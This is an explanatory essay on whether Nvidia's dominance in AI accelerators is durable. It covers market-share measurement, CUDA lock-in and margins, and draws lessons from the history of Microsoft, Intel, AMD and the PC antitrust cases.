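# Is Nvidia's dominance in AI accelerators durable? What the history of Microsoft and Intel suggests

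## What Nvidia sells, how its dominance is measured, and why it is compared with Wintel

Nvidia is an American company that designs most of the chips that run AI models. These chips, called accelerators, are built to do huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time, whereas the central processor (CPU) of an ordinary computer works through a few complicated tasks quickly. Nvidia calls its accelerators graphics processing units, or GPUs, because it first designed them to draw images for video games. Running a modern AI model mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers, and this work splits easily into pieces that a chip can process at the same time. Accelerators cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand for them still exceeds supply, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry.

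Investors and analysts often compare Nvidia's position with "Wintel", the combination of Microsoft Windows and Intel-compatible processors that dominated personal computers. The comparison is appealing because Wintel's dominance lasted for decades, and because Intel's part of it eventually eroded. But they do not always agree on which companies correspond to Microsoft and Intel, or on what it would mean for Nvidia's dominance to last.

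### Chips, racks, networks and software

AI accelerators are used for training and inference. Training runs a model over data and repeatedly makes small adjustments to its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A large training run links thousands of accelerators for weeks or months, so the connections between chips matter almost as much as the chips. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. A company that serves millions of users cares most about cost per token, which is the full cost of hardware, power and hosting divided by the number of tokens, or units of text, the model produces. Researchers who train models change their code constantly and want familiar tools. An operator running one model at enormous volume has more reason to adapt it to a cheaper chip, which is why many of Nvidia's rivals target inference first.

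Most of Nvidia's recent accelerators reach customers inside a rack, a cabinet-sized system that works as one computer. The usual model, the NVL72, holds 72 GPUs along with CPUs and the links between them. Epoch AI collected estimates of $2.6 million to $3.5 million for an NVL72 with chips from the Blackwell generation, which Nvidia launched in late 2024. Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin, began shipping in August 2026. Nvidia also sells the switches and cables that join racks into a cluster. On its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held that August, Nvidia put its revenue opportunity per gigawatt of data centre capacity at roughly $18 billion for the Hopper generation of 2022, $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin. Part of that growth comes from supplying more of the equipment in each data centre.

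CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, includes several layers of tools and libraries and runs only on Nvidia chips, but Nvidia earns little from software directly. Epoch AI estimates that software and cloud services together brought in about $2 billion in 2024, compared with roughly $100 billion for the compute business as a whole. Microsoft charged for Windows, whereas Nvidia recovers the value of its software through the price of its hardware, so a rival does not undercut Nvidia's prices by giving its own software away.

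In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia made $49 billion of its $89 billion in data centre revenue from hyperscalers, the few largest cloud and internet companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon. The other $40 billion came from smaller cloud companies, industrial firms and other enterprises.

### Lock-in

Suppose someone has owned the same brand of phone for ten years and sees a rival phone, just as good, for $200 less. To change, she would have to buy some apps again, move her photographs and learn new menus. These are switching costs, which include everything a buyer must spend or give up to change suppliers, including delay and risk. If she puts them at $300, she stays, and her current phone's maker can keep charging the extra $200. This is lock-in, which occurs when switching costs are high enough to keep a buyer with a supplier even though a rival is better or cheaper.

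Her family also has a group chat that works only on her brand of phone, and it becomes more useful with each relative who joins. This is a network effect, in which a product is worth more to each user as more people use it. A company launching an entirely new kind of phone would face a related problem. Her bank would not write an app for the phone until many customers owned one, and customers would not buy a phone without their bank's app. Economists call this the applications barrier to entry. The same problem can arise with accelerators, because AI developers write software for the chips that most people have, and people buy the chips that most software supports.

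An important difference between phones and accelerators is that much of the cost of leaving Nvidia is engineers' time, and rewriting a program costs about the same whether it will run on a hundred chips or a million. To use invented figures, if the rewriting costs $300 million and the rival chip saves $3,000 apiece, a buyer recovers the cost at 100,000 chips. A hyperscaler might buy that many in one order, but a university or start-up never will. Small buyers should therefore be much more locked in than large ones, and the large ones own most of the hardware. Epoch AI estimated that five American hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

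### Why estimates of Nvidia's share differ

Analysts measure Nvidia's dominance in at least three ways. Revenue share is Nvidia's share of all spending on accelerators. Share of installed capacity is how much of the world's AI computing power its chips provide. Gross margin, the percentage of revenue left after the direct cost of what was sold, indicates how far Nvidia can price above its costs.

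Published shares run from about 60% to about 90%, and occasionally beyond. Peddie, in *AI processor sales are moving all the needles*, counted 108 companies in the business and gave one of them 95% of the market. The spread comes largely from the choice of what to count. Google designs an accelerator called the TPU and Amazon one called Trainium, and both companies have installed them mainly in their own data centres. An analyst who adds up chips that one company sells to another leaves most of these out. An analyst who adds up everything in the world's data centres includes them, and they are numerous. Google held more AI computing capacity than any other owner at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI traced this to its TPUs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* put Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. (One H100-equivalent is the computing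 capacity of a single Nvidia H100, the main chip of the Hopper generation.)

Price widens the gap further. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a Trainium2 chip costs Amazon about $4,000 and notes that it has around two thirds of the computing power of an H100, which sells for more than $20,000. Amazon therefore pays about $6,000 for the capacity of one H100. If Nvidia supplied 65 of every 100 H100-equivalents at $20,000 each and custom chips supplied the other 35 at $6,000 each, Nvidia would have 65% of the capacity and 86% of the spending, and a headline could correctly report either figure.

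Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia chips made up about 65% of the AI computing capacity accumulated by the end of 2025. Most chip companies do not publish unit sales, so the group has to derive them. For Nvidia, it divides quarterly revenue from computing products, excluding networking, among chip models based on what executives have told investors, then divides each model's revenue by its estimated price. For Google, it starts with Broadcom, which turns Google's TPU designs into finished chips. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025. Around 65% of that came from custom accelerators, and Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion to Google. It then estimates what the parts of each TPU cost, adds a profit margin of about 60% for Broadcom, and divides Google's spending by the resulting price, around $12,000 for the seventh-generation TPU. For Amazon, it relies mainly on the company's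 statement that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips were in place.

Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's shipments were fairly close to the company's own figures. Nvidia disclosed in late 2025 that it had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China, and Epoch AI's method had given 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its estimate for Amazon was less accurate. Before the company disclosed its figure, Epoch AI had estimated 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, 1.8 times the actual number. But the world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents, so an error of that size would change Nvidia's share by only about two percentage points. Epoch AI also leaves out smaller chip makers, which it thinks account for less than a tenth of the world's stock. Including them could lower Nvidia's share from 65% to about 59%.

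The 65% figure is a reasonable snapshot but a poor end point for a trend, because Epoch AI's earlier data are less complete. Epoch AI tracks TPUs only from 2023, although Google had already been using them for years, and models Amazon's chips only from 2024. A trend line that starts in 2022 therefore leaves out Google's chips at first and overstates Nvidia's early share. Part of any later decline comes from the data becoming more complete.

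Cumulative figures also go out of date quickly. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Josh You's more recent *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that the computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. That quarter's shipments equalled two fifths of all the computing power Google had held nine months earlier. Nvidia's data centre revenue grew 21% in roughly the same period. Revenue and computing power are different quantities, and one quarter is limited evidence, but the comparison suggests that Nvidia's share of new capacity was falling in the autumn of 2026.

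The distinction between chips companies sell and chips they make for their own use is also becoming less clear. Michael Parekh (2026) reported in *AI: Google's TPU Moment* that in October 2026 OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs and Oracle became the first major cloud company besides Google to offer them. Counts of chips for sale will now have to include some of Google's.

Nvidia's share of the inference market is harder to measure. According to Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (2026), Nvidia does not report training and inference revenue separately, so every published share is an outsider's estimate. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, described Nvidia's dominance as extending from training deeper into inference, although rivals were commonly expected to take inference first. Capacity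 figures cannot settle the question, because the H100-equivalent is based on a chip's top speed at one type of arithmetic. Two chips with the same rating can evidently differ a lot in how much useful inference they do, since Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6 times while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

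Nvidia's share is also very high in research papers. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects 49,339 mentions of accelerators in AI papers for the year, extrapolating from counts up to 1 June, and about 91% of them (44,715) are of Nvidia chips. Mentions of TPUs fell 7% from 2025, even as Google was installing them in vast numbers. Air Street Press attributes this to leading labs publishing less of their best work and to researchers often not naming the underlying chip when they use a model through a cloud service. The 91% is therefore better evidence of which chips researchers who publish learn to program than of which chips the largest buyers install. It still matters because AI companies hire these researchers.

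### Revenue and margin in late 2026

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of this, or 93%. The company announced these results days after Jensen Huang, its co-founder and chief executive, resigned, and after its shares had fallen more than 36% in a month (Oreskovic, 2026, *Nvidia raised next year's sales target by tens of billions of dollars*).

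| Quarter ending | Revenue | Gross margin | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | 73.4% | $31.9 billion |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | 75.0% | $59.7 billion |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 74.8% | $65.3 billion |
| January 2027 (Nvidia's forecast) | $130 billion, plus or minus 3% | 71–72% | no forecast |

A gross margin of 75% means that goods that cost Nvidia $25 sell for $100. The gap may be wider on the chip alone. Epoch AI estimates that a B200, a Blackwell-generation chip, costs about $6,400 to produce, and Huang said in 2024 that it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000.

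*NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (AleksandarK, 2026) reprints the outlook containing the forecast of 71–72%. The outlook also assumes no sales of data centre computing products in China. In August, Nvidia had warned investors that margins would fall, because memory chip prices had risen more than it expected and were heading higher. It said margins would reach their low point in the quarter to January 2027, then settle at 72–73% in fiscal 2028 (the year to January 2028), once its own price increases took effect. The low point would be close to the 72.4% margin that Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* records for mid-2025.

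The lower gross margin Nvidia has forecast is consistent with a company that passes its extra costs on to customers dollar for dollar, which a supplier under pressure from rivals would have trouble doing. Say a product sells for $100 and costs $25, and more expensive memory raises the cost to $28.50. The margin drops from 75% to 71.5%. If Nvidia then raises the price by $3.50, it still earns $75 on each unit, but its margin recovers only to 72.5%, which is inside the forecast range. Total gross profit should rise from about $87 billion in the October quarter to about $93 billion in the next, although the next quarter has an extra week and the weekly figure is roughly level.

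Customers may accept these prices because they are locked in or because they can't get enough chips from anyone, and Nvidia's results don't show which. In August, Nvidia told investors that customers' forecasts implied its sales would double in fiscal 2028, but that it expected growth of only about 70% because of a supply shortage that would last at least until the end of that year. In November it raised the growth forecast to 75%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (2026). It has also taken on $540 billion of commitments to suppliers and customers, according to Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Scarcity and lock-in both produce high margins, but scarcity ends when factories catch up with demand. Until then, Nvidia's margin is weak evidence of how strongly CUDA locks in its users. Rivals'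 sales are also weak evidence, since a buyer who takes a TPU because Nvidia has sold out may still prefer Nvidia.

### Who plays Windows and who plays Intel

In the simplest version of the Wintel comparison, Nvidia's GPUs correspond to Intel's processors, and CUDA corresponds to Windows as the platform that developers write for. On this reading, Nvidia is in a stronger position than either of the older companies, because Microsoft and Intel had to share the profits of the PC and Nvidia has no such partner. Windows also ran on compatible processors from AMD, Intel's smaller rival, while CUDA runs only on Nvidia's chips. The comparison is weakest on customers, because Wintel's dominance rested on millions of households and offices that could not have commissioned their own processors, whereas Nvidia's customers include Google and Amazon, which already have.

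The Register, a technology news site, proposed a different pair in 2025: OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Nvidia. OpenAI supplies the software that people use, and Nvidia supplies the hardware that runs it. That year the two announced a deal for 10 gigawatts of Nvidia chips and a $100 billion investment by Nvidia. But little ties OpenAI's software to Nvidia's chips. A Windows program of the 1990s consisted of instructions for Intel-compatible processors, so its users needed that type of chip. ChatGPT users send text to a data centre and don't know which chip handles it, which leaves OpenAI free to use other chips. By mid-2026 OpenAI had publicly disclosed contracts for 26 gigawatts of computing capacity. Air Street Press counts 16 of those gigawatts as non-Nvidia, though much of that capacity is still only under contract.

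In *OpenAI's Windows Play* (2025), Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, compares OpenAI to Windows and Nvidia to Intel. IBM chose Intel's processor for its personal computer but did not want to depend on one supplier. Because IBM had the customers, it could make Intel license the design to AMD. It made no such demand of Microsoft, and over the following decades Microsoft captured more of the PC's value than Intel did. Thompson thinks OpenAI's position resembles IBM's with its suppliers and Microsoft's with its users. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy 6 gigawatts of AMD chips and received the right to acquire about a tenth of AMD's shares if it meets certain milestones. Thompson reads the deal as a way to create a second supplier that keeps Nvidia's prices down. He argues that Nvidia's long-term pricing power will shrink if OpenAI becomes the software layer that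 matters, even if Nvidia still takes most of the profit in chips.

The argument depends heavily on that "if". Windows had no serious rival on the PC, whereas the developers of leading models that run on Nvidia's chips include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the maker of Grok. A supplier with several strong customers is harder to squeeze than one with a single gatekeeper. No squeeze has appeared so far. Nvidia's margin rose in the year after Thompson wrote, and the company is now raising prices. But he was writing about the long term, and he granted that Nvidia was well placed as long as electric power remained the limiting factor, because buyers short of power want the most computation per watt.

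These versions disagree partly because "durable" can refer to Nvidia's share, its prices or its profits, which do not always move together. If Nvidia has an 80% share of a $100 billion market and a 75% margin, its gross profit is $60 billion. If the market then triples while Nvidia's share falls to 55% and its margin to 60%, its dominance has eroded by the first two measures, but its gross profit has grown to $99 billion. Profit can also collapse while share and prices hold, if customers build fewer data centres. And if Nvidia kept every customer by cutting its prices 40%, with costs unchanged, its share would stay the same but its gross profit on each chip would fall by more than half. This last case is closest to Thompson's, in which Nvidia still sells most of the world's accelerators but its customers keep much more of the money.

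## The PC from 1981 to the early 2000s: how Windows and Intel held their position

IBM entered the personal computer market in August 1981 with a machine that a small, separate unit had built largely from other companies' parts. The unit bought the processor from Intel and licensed Microsoft's operating system, the program that controls the hardware and lets other programs run. It also published the technical specifications so that other firms could make software and add-on cards for the machine. This open design got the PC to market quickly, but it left IBM with exclusive control over little besides its brand and the BIOS, a small program that starts the machine and handles its hardware.

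The BIOS gave IBM little protection. Compaq, a Texas start-up, wrote its own version without copying IBM's code and released a compatible PC in November 1982. From 1984 Phoenix Technologies licensed another version to any manufacturer. Microsoft was free to sell its operating system to IBM's rivals and licensed it to more than 70 companies within a year. A manufacturer could now buy everything it needed to build an IBM-compatible PC, or "clone", and many sold theirs for less than IBM charged.

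IBM tried to regain control in 1987 with the PS/2, a line of PCs that did not accept existing add-on cards. It offered other manufacturers a licence to copy the design, but asked for royalties on the compatible machines they had already sold as well as on new ones. A group of large manufacturers designed an alternative, and most buyers stayed with the cheaper clones. IBM also had trouble internally. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson found that its free-standing PC unit competed well at first, but had to share key assets with the rest of the company as it grew. The resulting conflict ended with the old business in charge of the PC unit, which effectively crippled the unit.

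IBM's requirement that Intel license its processor to AMD was ordinary practice. *Competing Complements* (Casadesus-Masanell, Nalebuff and Yoffie, 2007) reports that most computer manufacturers of the time would not use a new chip unless its designer licensed a second source. Intel and AMD had signed a broad technology-sharing agreement in 1976, but in 1985 Intel decided that AMD was not offering technology of comparable value and stopped honouring it. Intel then kept its next processor, the 386, to itself. Richard Tedlow, a Harvard business historian, believes this decision probably saved Intel from bankruptcy (Halfhill, 2009, *How Intel Got Big*).

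Intel accepted IBM's demand for a second source in 1981, but by the mid-1980s it could refuse because PC users owned a large stock of software that ran only on x86 processors. Compaq began selling a 386 machine in 1986, months before IBM did, and only Intel sold 386-compatible chips until AMD released its own in 1991. IBM's second-source rule therefore failed just as PC makers came to need it. But the licence AMD had gained through that rule, and the decade of litigation that followed, left Intel with a rival that could legally sell compatible processors, which Microsoft never had.

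### How the lock-in worked

Software companies sold PC programs as binaries, files of instructions that one type of processor can execute directly. A program also relied on Windows for routine work such as drawing a menu or saving a file, which it requested through application programming interfaces, or APIs. Windows 98 had nearly ten thousand of them. A typical program was thus tied to both the processor and the operating system, and its buyer could not adapt it because the developer kept the source code, the readable version that programmers edit. (AI companies usually have the source code of their own models, which is an important difference.)

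The fullest account of the resulting applications barrier is the *Findings of Fact* that Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia issued in 1999 in the government's antitrust case against Microsoft. A program was expensive to write but cost almost nothing to copy, so developers wrote first for the system with the most users. They adapted a program to other systems only if the extra sales would cover the cost. Windows had more than 70,000 programs by the late 1990s, and its share of operating systems for Intel-compatible PCs had exceeded 90% every year for a decade.

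Higher Windows prices did little to weaken the barrier facing rival operating systems. Windows made up a small part of a PC's price, so even a large increase in the licence fee barely changed what a buyer paid. Existing owners who switched to Apple had to buy a new computer and new programs, which cost far more than the increase. A Microsoft study of November 1997 found that the company could charge $49 for an upgrade to Windows 98 but would maximise revenue at $89, and Microsoft chose $89. The company did not consider the prices of rival operating systems when it set its own.

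IBM tried to overcome the barrier with OS/2 Warp, an operating system it launched in late 1994. It spent tens of millions of dollars to attract developers and tried to copy part of the Windows APIs so that Windows programs would run unchanged. The copying failed because Microsoft kept adding APIs, so IBM could never promise that every new Windows program would work. OS/2 peaked at about 2,500 programs and 10% of the market, and IBM stopped trying to attract developers in 1996. IBM's PC division estimated in 1995 that it would lose 70% to 90% of its sales volume if it did not offer Windows 95.

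A critique from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, challenged the role of those 70,000 programs in the ruling. A rival did not need that many, since no one uses more than a tiny fraction of them. But different buyers need different programs, and Apple's Macintosh, with more than 12,000, still could not attract enough users to restrain Microsoft's prices. Small systems could survive in a niche. BeOS, which specialised in multimedia, had about 1,000 programs and 750,000 users, nearly all of whom kept Windows on the same machine.

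Existing programs protected Microsoft and Intel from competitors, so the companies' new products had to run them. Each new version of Windows ran programs written for earlier versions, and each new x86 processor executed the instructions of its predecessors. Users could upgrade without giving up their programs, and developers could expect them to upgrade. A rival had to persuade users to replace their programs and developers to write new ones.

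Intel also gained from volume. Chip factories and new designs cost billions of dollars, whether they yield a million chips or a hundred million. If a new generation cost a hypothetical $2 billion, that would be $40 a chip for a company that sold 50 million and $2,000 for one that sold a million. Intel had its volume because of the software that ran on its chips, and the sales paid for better factories, which helped it keep up with rivals' cleverer designs.

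The barrier's one weak point was what the District Court called middleware, a layer of software that sat on top of Windows, also ran on other systems, and could have programs written for it. Netscape's web browser ran on more than fifteen operating systems, and Sun Microsystems designed its Java language so that a program would run on any of them. Bill Gates, Microsoft's chief executive, warned his managers in May 1995 that Netscape's strategy would "commoditize the underlying operating system". If enough developers wrote for middleware, users would no longer care which operating system they used. Judge Jackson thought this was possible but would take several years.

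### Why Microsoft and Intel cooperated and fought

An operating system and a processor are complements, products worth little without each other. Microsoft and Intel both wanted people to buy more PCs, but each also wanted a larger share of what each buyer paid. The French economist Augustin Cournot analysed this kind of problem in 1838 using copper and zinc, which combine to make brass.

Suppose that chips and operating systems cost nothing to produce, and that PC makers would buy 300 million sets of the two a year if both were free, and one million fewer for each dollar added to the combined price. A single company that owned both would charge $150 for the set, sell 150 million and earn $22.5 billion. Two separate owners would each charge $100, sell 100 million sets and earn $10 billion apiece, or $20 billion together. Each sets its price too high because the other loses half the revenue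 from every lost sale, so both the companies and their customers are worse off.

If competition pushes the price of the chip down to $20, the owner of the operating system can charge $140, sell 140 million copies and earn $19.6 billion, almost twice as much as before. Each company therefore earns more when the other's part is cheap, which gave Microsoft reason to welcome AMD.

Cournot also showed that two such monopolists earn equal profits, before fixed costs, even if one has much higher production costs. Write *D(P)* for the number of sets sold at combined price *P*, and *p* and *c* for one company's price and unit cost. The company's profit is highest when

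(*p* − *c*) *D*′(*P*) + *D*(*P*) = 0, so that *p* − *c* = −*D*(*P*) / *D*′(*P*).

The right-hand side depends only on the combined price, so it is the same for both companies, and they must earn equal profits on each set. A company that cuts its own costs therefore has to share the benefit with its partner, so it has less reason to cut them.

Intel earned its profit when someone bought a PC, whereas Microsoft later sold that person upgrades and Office programs as well. Microsoft therefore had more reason to keep the initial price low so that more people would buy PCs. *Wintel* (Casadesus-Masanell and Yoffie, 2007) presents a formal model of the two companies' relationship and finds conflicts over prices, the timing of new releases and who captured the most value at each stage of a product generation. In the model, Intel takes advantage of Microsoft's low prices by setting its own too high.

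It might seem to follow that Microsoft always gained from AMD's presence, but Casadesus-Masanell and colleagues found an exception. If buyers see AMD's chips as nearly as good as Intel's, competition brings chip prices down and Microsoft benefits. If AMD's chips are much worse and Microsoft expects large later sales, Microsoft may cut its own price so far that Intel can raise its price and take more of the total. A weak second supplier can thus leave the other partner worse off than no second supplier at all. (Yoffie, who worked on both papers, was a director of Intel.)

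Although Microsoft and Intel quarrelled, they took most of the PC industry's profits. In most years of the 1990s, their combined profits exceeded those of all PC makers. In 2004 they together earned more than $15 billion, while the three largest PC makers earned about $2.5 billion from PCs. IBM lost more than $1 billion on PCs in 1998 alone.

The sharpest recorded fight between Microsoft and Intel was over Native Signal Processing (NSP), software Intel wrote in the mid-1990s to improve video and graphics on its processors. Intel wanted programs that would make people buy faster chips, and it thought Windows was holding such programs back. But NSP had its own APIs, and Intel was preparing versions for other operating systems, so programs written for NSP would be easier to move away from Windows. Microsoft also complained that Intel had not tested NSP enough and that the software might not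 be ready for Windows 95. The District Court accepted those worries as genuine but judged that the threat to Windows mattered more to Microsoft.

Gates met Andrew Grove, Intel's chief executive, in July 1995 and tried to persuade him "to basically not ship NSP". Microsoft offered to add similar functions to Windows and pressed the large PC makers not to install Intel's version. Intel gave in by the end of the month. At a second meeting, on 2 August, Gates told Grove that Microsoft might not support Intel's next processors if Intel kept developing software that competed with Windows. Intel agreed to stop that too. More than three years later, Microsoft had not added some of NSP's main features to Windows.

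Microsoft prevailed over Intel because PC makers would not buy a processor that did not work well with Windows, whereas Windows could run on chips from AMD and a few smaller companies. Both companies still hedged against depending on each other. The Los Angeles Times (1998) described how Intel had invested in NextStep, Steve Jobs's effort to build a rival operating system, while Intel and Microsoft stayed in regular contact about their main products. Intel also had to be careful when it expanded into markets for products that complemented its processors. Gawer and Henderson found that it tried to commit to making some money there, but not too much, so that other companies would keep investing.

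### Why better chips lost

In the 1990s, several groups competed with Intel using RISC processors, a simpler type that many engineers considered a better basis for fast chips than Intel's x86 design. Microsoft helped them by making Windows NT, its operating system for business machines, adaptable to different processors, as one would expect of a company that profits from cheap chips.

The Advanced Computing Environment (ACE) consortium was the broadest of these alliances. Its founders in April 1991 included Compaq, Microsoft, the computer maker DEC and the chip designer MIPS. MIPS had a fast new 64-bit processor and licensed its designs to several manufacturers, so PC makers would no longer have had to depend on Intel. But the alliance had fallen apart by the time Windows NT appeared in July 1993. DEC announced its own processor in February 1992. Soon afterwards Silicon Graphics, which made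 workstations, agreed to buy MIPS, so other members would have had to rely on a competitor. Compaq withdrew that spring. No company had many MIPS programs to sell, and each partner had another product to fall back on.

Apple, IBM and Motorola formed a second alliance in 1991 to develop the PowerPC. The first models were smaller and cheaper to make than Intel's Pentium and performed about as well. Apple began moving its Macintosh computers to the new chip in 1994 and included an emulator, a program that imitates another processor, so that old software would still run. The move worked because Apple controlled both the machine and its operating system. The PowerPC had almost no success outside Apple. Windows NT for PowerPC arrived in 1995, but ordinary Windows programs were still compiled for x86 processors, and Microsoft dropped the version about two years later. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate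 More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) puts PowerPC's share of processor sales at 2% in 2003.

DEC's Alpha was the fastest microprocessor on the market for much of the 1990s, and it could run existing x86 Windows programs using FX!32, software DEC released in 1996. The first time a user ran a program, FX!32 emulated it and recorded which parts were used. It then translated those parts into Alpha instructions in the background and saved the result, so the program ran faster the next time.

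Translation solved much of the compatibility problem but lost much of the speed advantage. If a chip is twice as fast as Intel's but runs translated programs at half speed, the buyer has paid more for a machine that runs them no faster. Intel was also catching up. Its Pentium Pro of 1995 converted x86 instructions into simpler internal ones and roughly matched leading RISC chips on everyday calculations. DEC sold far too few Alphas to match Intel's spending on factories. Compaq bought DEC in 1998, support for Windows on Alpha ended the next year, and Compaq announced in 2001 that it would stop developing the chip.

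These defeats fit a pattern that the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein described in *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry* (1999). They argued that a new computer platform rarely displaces an established one by competing with it directly from the start. Successful platforms usually began with users whom the old platform served badly, as the PC did with hobbyists, and entered the old platform's markets later. They also argued that control changes hands more easily when several companies supply the main parts of a platform, since a supplier of one part can already challenge the leader. Microsoft and Intel took control of the PC from IBM in this way, as the suppliers of its operating system and processor.

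### AMD and the chips Intel had already sold

AMD avoided the software problem because its processors ran the same programs as Intel's. The two companies sold about 95% of PC processors, and Intel sold far more than AMD. In 2007, more than 80% of the world's new PCs still had an Intel processor and Windows. Intel's gross margin reached about 62% in 2000, one of its best years, compared with about 75% for Nvidia in 2026. Intel earned that margin with a compatible rival in the market, so it is unclear how much AMD constrained it.

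Goettler and Gordon tried to answer this with data on prices, production costs, sales and processor speeds for the 48 quarters from 1993 to 2004. They could not observe a world without AMD, so they built a model of the industry. In each quarter of the model, AMD and Intel set prices and decide how much to spend on research, which may not produce a faster chip. The company that is behind can improve more easily because it can learn from the leader. Consumers compare the new chips with the one they own and decide whether to buy now or wait. The economists chose the model's parameters so that its average prices, sales and rates of improvement matched the real ones, then ran it again without AMD.

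| | AMD and Intel | Intel alone |
|---|---|---|
| Industry research spending per quarter | $830 million | $1,672 million |
| Rate of innovation (index) | 0.599 | 0.624 |
| Prices | baseline | 50% higher |
| Consumers' net benefit | baseline | $12 billion a year lower |

Without AMD, Intel's chips would have improved about 4% faster. Chips do not wear out, and 82% of PC purchases in 2004 replaced an existing PC, so Intel's most persistent competition came from the processors its customers already owned. As a monopolist, Intel would still have had to make chips good enough to persuade those customers to upgrade, and it could have charged more when they did. Consumers would have been worse off overall because the higher prices would have outweighed the faster progress.

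Microsoft faced the same problem, since old copies of Windows never wear out either. It largely avoided the problem because its licence barred users from moving Windows to another machine, so almost everyone who bought a new PC paid for Windows again. Microsoft could rely on Intel's faster chips to make people replace their PCs.

The innovation result depends on market conditions. When Goettler and Gordon assumed that buyers cared much more about quality and less about price, two competitors innovated faster than one. A monopolist also innovated less if many more of its customers were first-time buyers. Both conditions arguably describe AI accelerators in 2026 better than PCs in 2004. The computing power sold each quarter has been growing so fast that older Nvidia chips offer little competition to new ones. That would change if growth slowed, because Nvidia would depend much more on replacing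 chips that still work.

### The conduct that authorities challenged

Microsoft also used contracts to protect its position. In the early 1990s it charged many PC makers a fee for every machine they sold, including those with another operating system, so a manufacturer that installed a rival's system paid for both. Microsoft agreed to stop using these "per-processor" licences in 1994 under a settlement with the US government.

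Microsoft still had other ways to reward and punish PC makers. It offered IBM $8 off each copy of Windows 95 on several conditions, including that IBM mention no other operating system in its PC advertisements. The discount would have saved IBM $40 million to $48 million in a year, but accepting it would effectively have meant abandoning OS/2, and IBM refused. In July 1995, three days after IBM said it would install its own office programs on its PCs, Microsoft broke off talks over the Windows 95 licence. IBM got its licence late and paid more than Compaq did.

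The US government and a group of states sued Microsoft in 1998, mainly over its efforts to keep Netscape's browser and Java from weakening the applications barrier. Judge Jackson ruled against the company and in June 2000 ordered it split into two companies, one for Windows and one for applications. An appeals court overturned the break-up in 2001 but upheld the central ruling that Microsoft had illegally maintained a monopoly. The settlement that followed barred Microsoft from retaliating against PC makers that supported rival software and required it to disclose more of its APIs, but Windows remained dominant on the PC.

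In Intel's first major antitrust case, the US Federal Trade Commission accused it in 1998 of abusing a monopoly by withholding technical information from customers that had patent disputes with it. Intel settled in 1999 and accepted limits on the practice. Shapiro (2002), an economist who had been Intel's expert witness, noted that the case drew enormous attention because it coincided with the Microsoft case.

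The longer fight was over rebates. AMD sued Intel in 2005 and, according to eWeek, accused it of forcing large customers into exclusive or nearly exclusive deals and threatening those that chose AMD. A rebate given only to customers who buy nearly all their chips from one supplier can shut out a rival even if the rival's product is cheaper. For example, suppose a PC maker needs 100 chips and must buy at least 70 from Intel because AMD can supply only 30. Intel charges $100 a chip but takes $10 off each one if the customer buys at least 95. Buying all 100 from Intel costs $9,000. Buying 70 costs $7,000, so AMD must charge less than $2,000 for its 30 chips, or about $67 each, to compete with an Intel chip that costs $90 after the rebate.

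In 2009, Intel paid AMD $1.25 billion to settle, and the European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion (about $1.45 billion) for giving rebates to PC makers and paying some of them to delay or cancel products with AMD chips. *Wintel Under the Antitrust Microscope* (Hawker, 2009) compared the case with Microsoft's because in both a dominant supplier had used its hold over PC makers to keep rivals' products off their machines.

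The EU's Court of Justice sent the rebate case back to the lower court in 2017 because that court had not properly examined whether an equally efficient rival could have matched Intel's offers. The lower court annulled the fine in 2022, finding the Commission's analysis of that question inadequate, and the Court of Justice upheld that ruling in October 2024. Intel's payments to delay AMD products were still held to be illegal, and the Commission imposed a new fine of €376 million for them in 2023. The lower court reduced it to about €237 million in December 2025, some two decades after the conduct.

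## x86 after 2003: how Intel's position eroded

Intel sold more than four fifths of the world's x86 processors in 2003. *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market* (Lilly, 2026) reports that Intel's share was 66.1% in the third quarter of 2026, based on shipment counts from Mercury Research. These figures understate Intel's decline because they cover only x86 chips. They leave out nearly every phone, every recent Mac and many cloud servers, which use processors based on Arm, a rival instruction set that the British company Arm licenses to chip designers. If Arm chips went into 15 of every 100 new PCs and servers, for example, Intel's share of those machines would be 56%.

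Intel lost ground to AMD, to phones, to large customers that designed their own processors, and to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for other firms. These losses began separately and later reinforced one another.

### AMD's 64-bit chips and its return in servers

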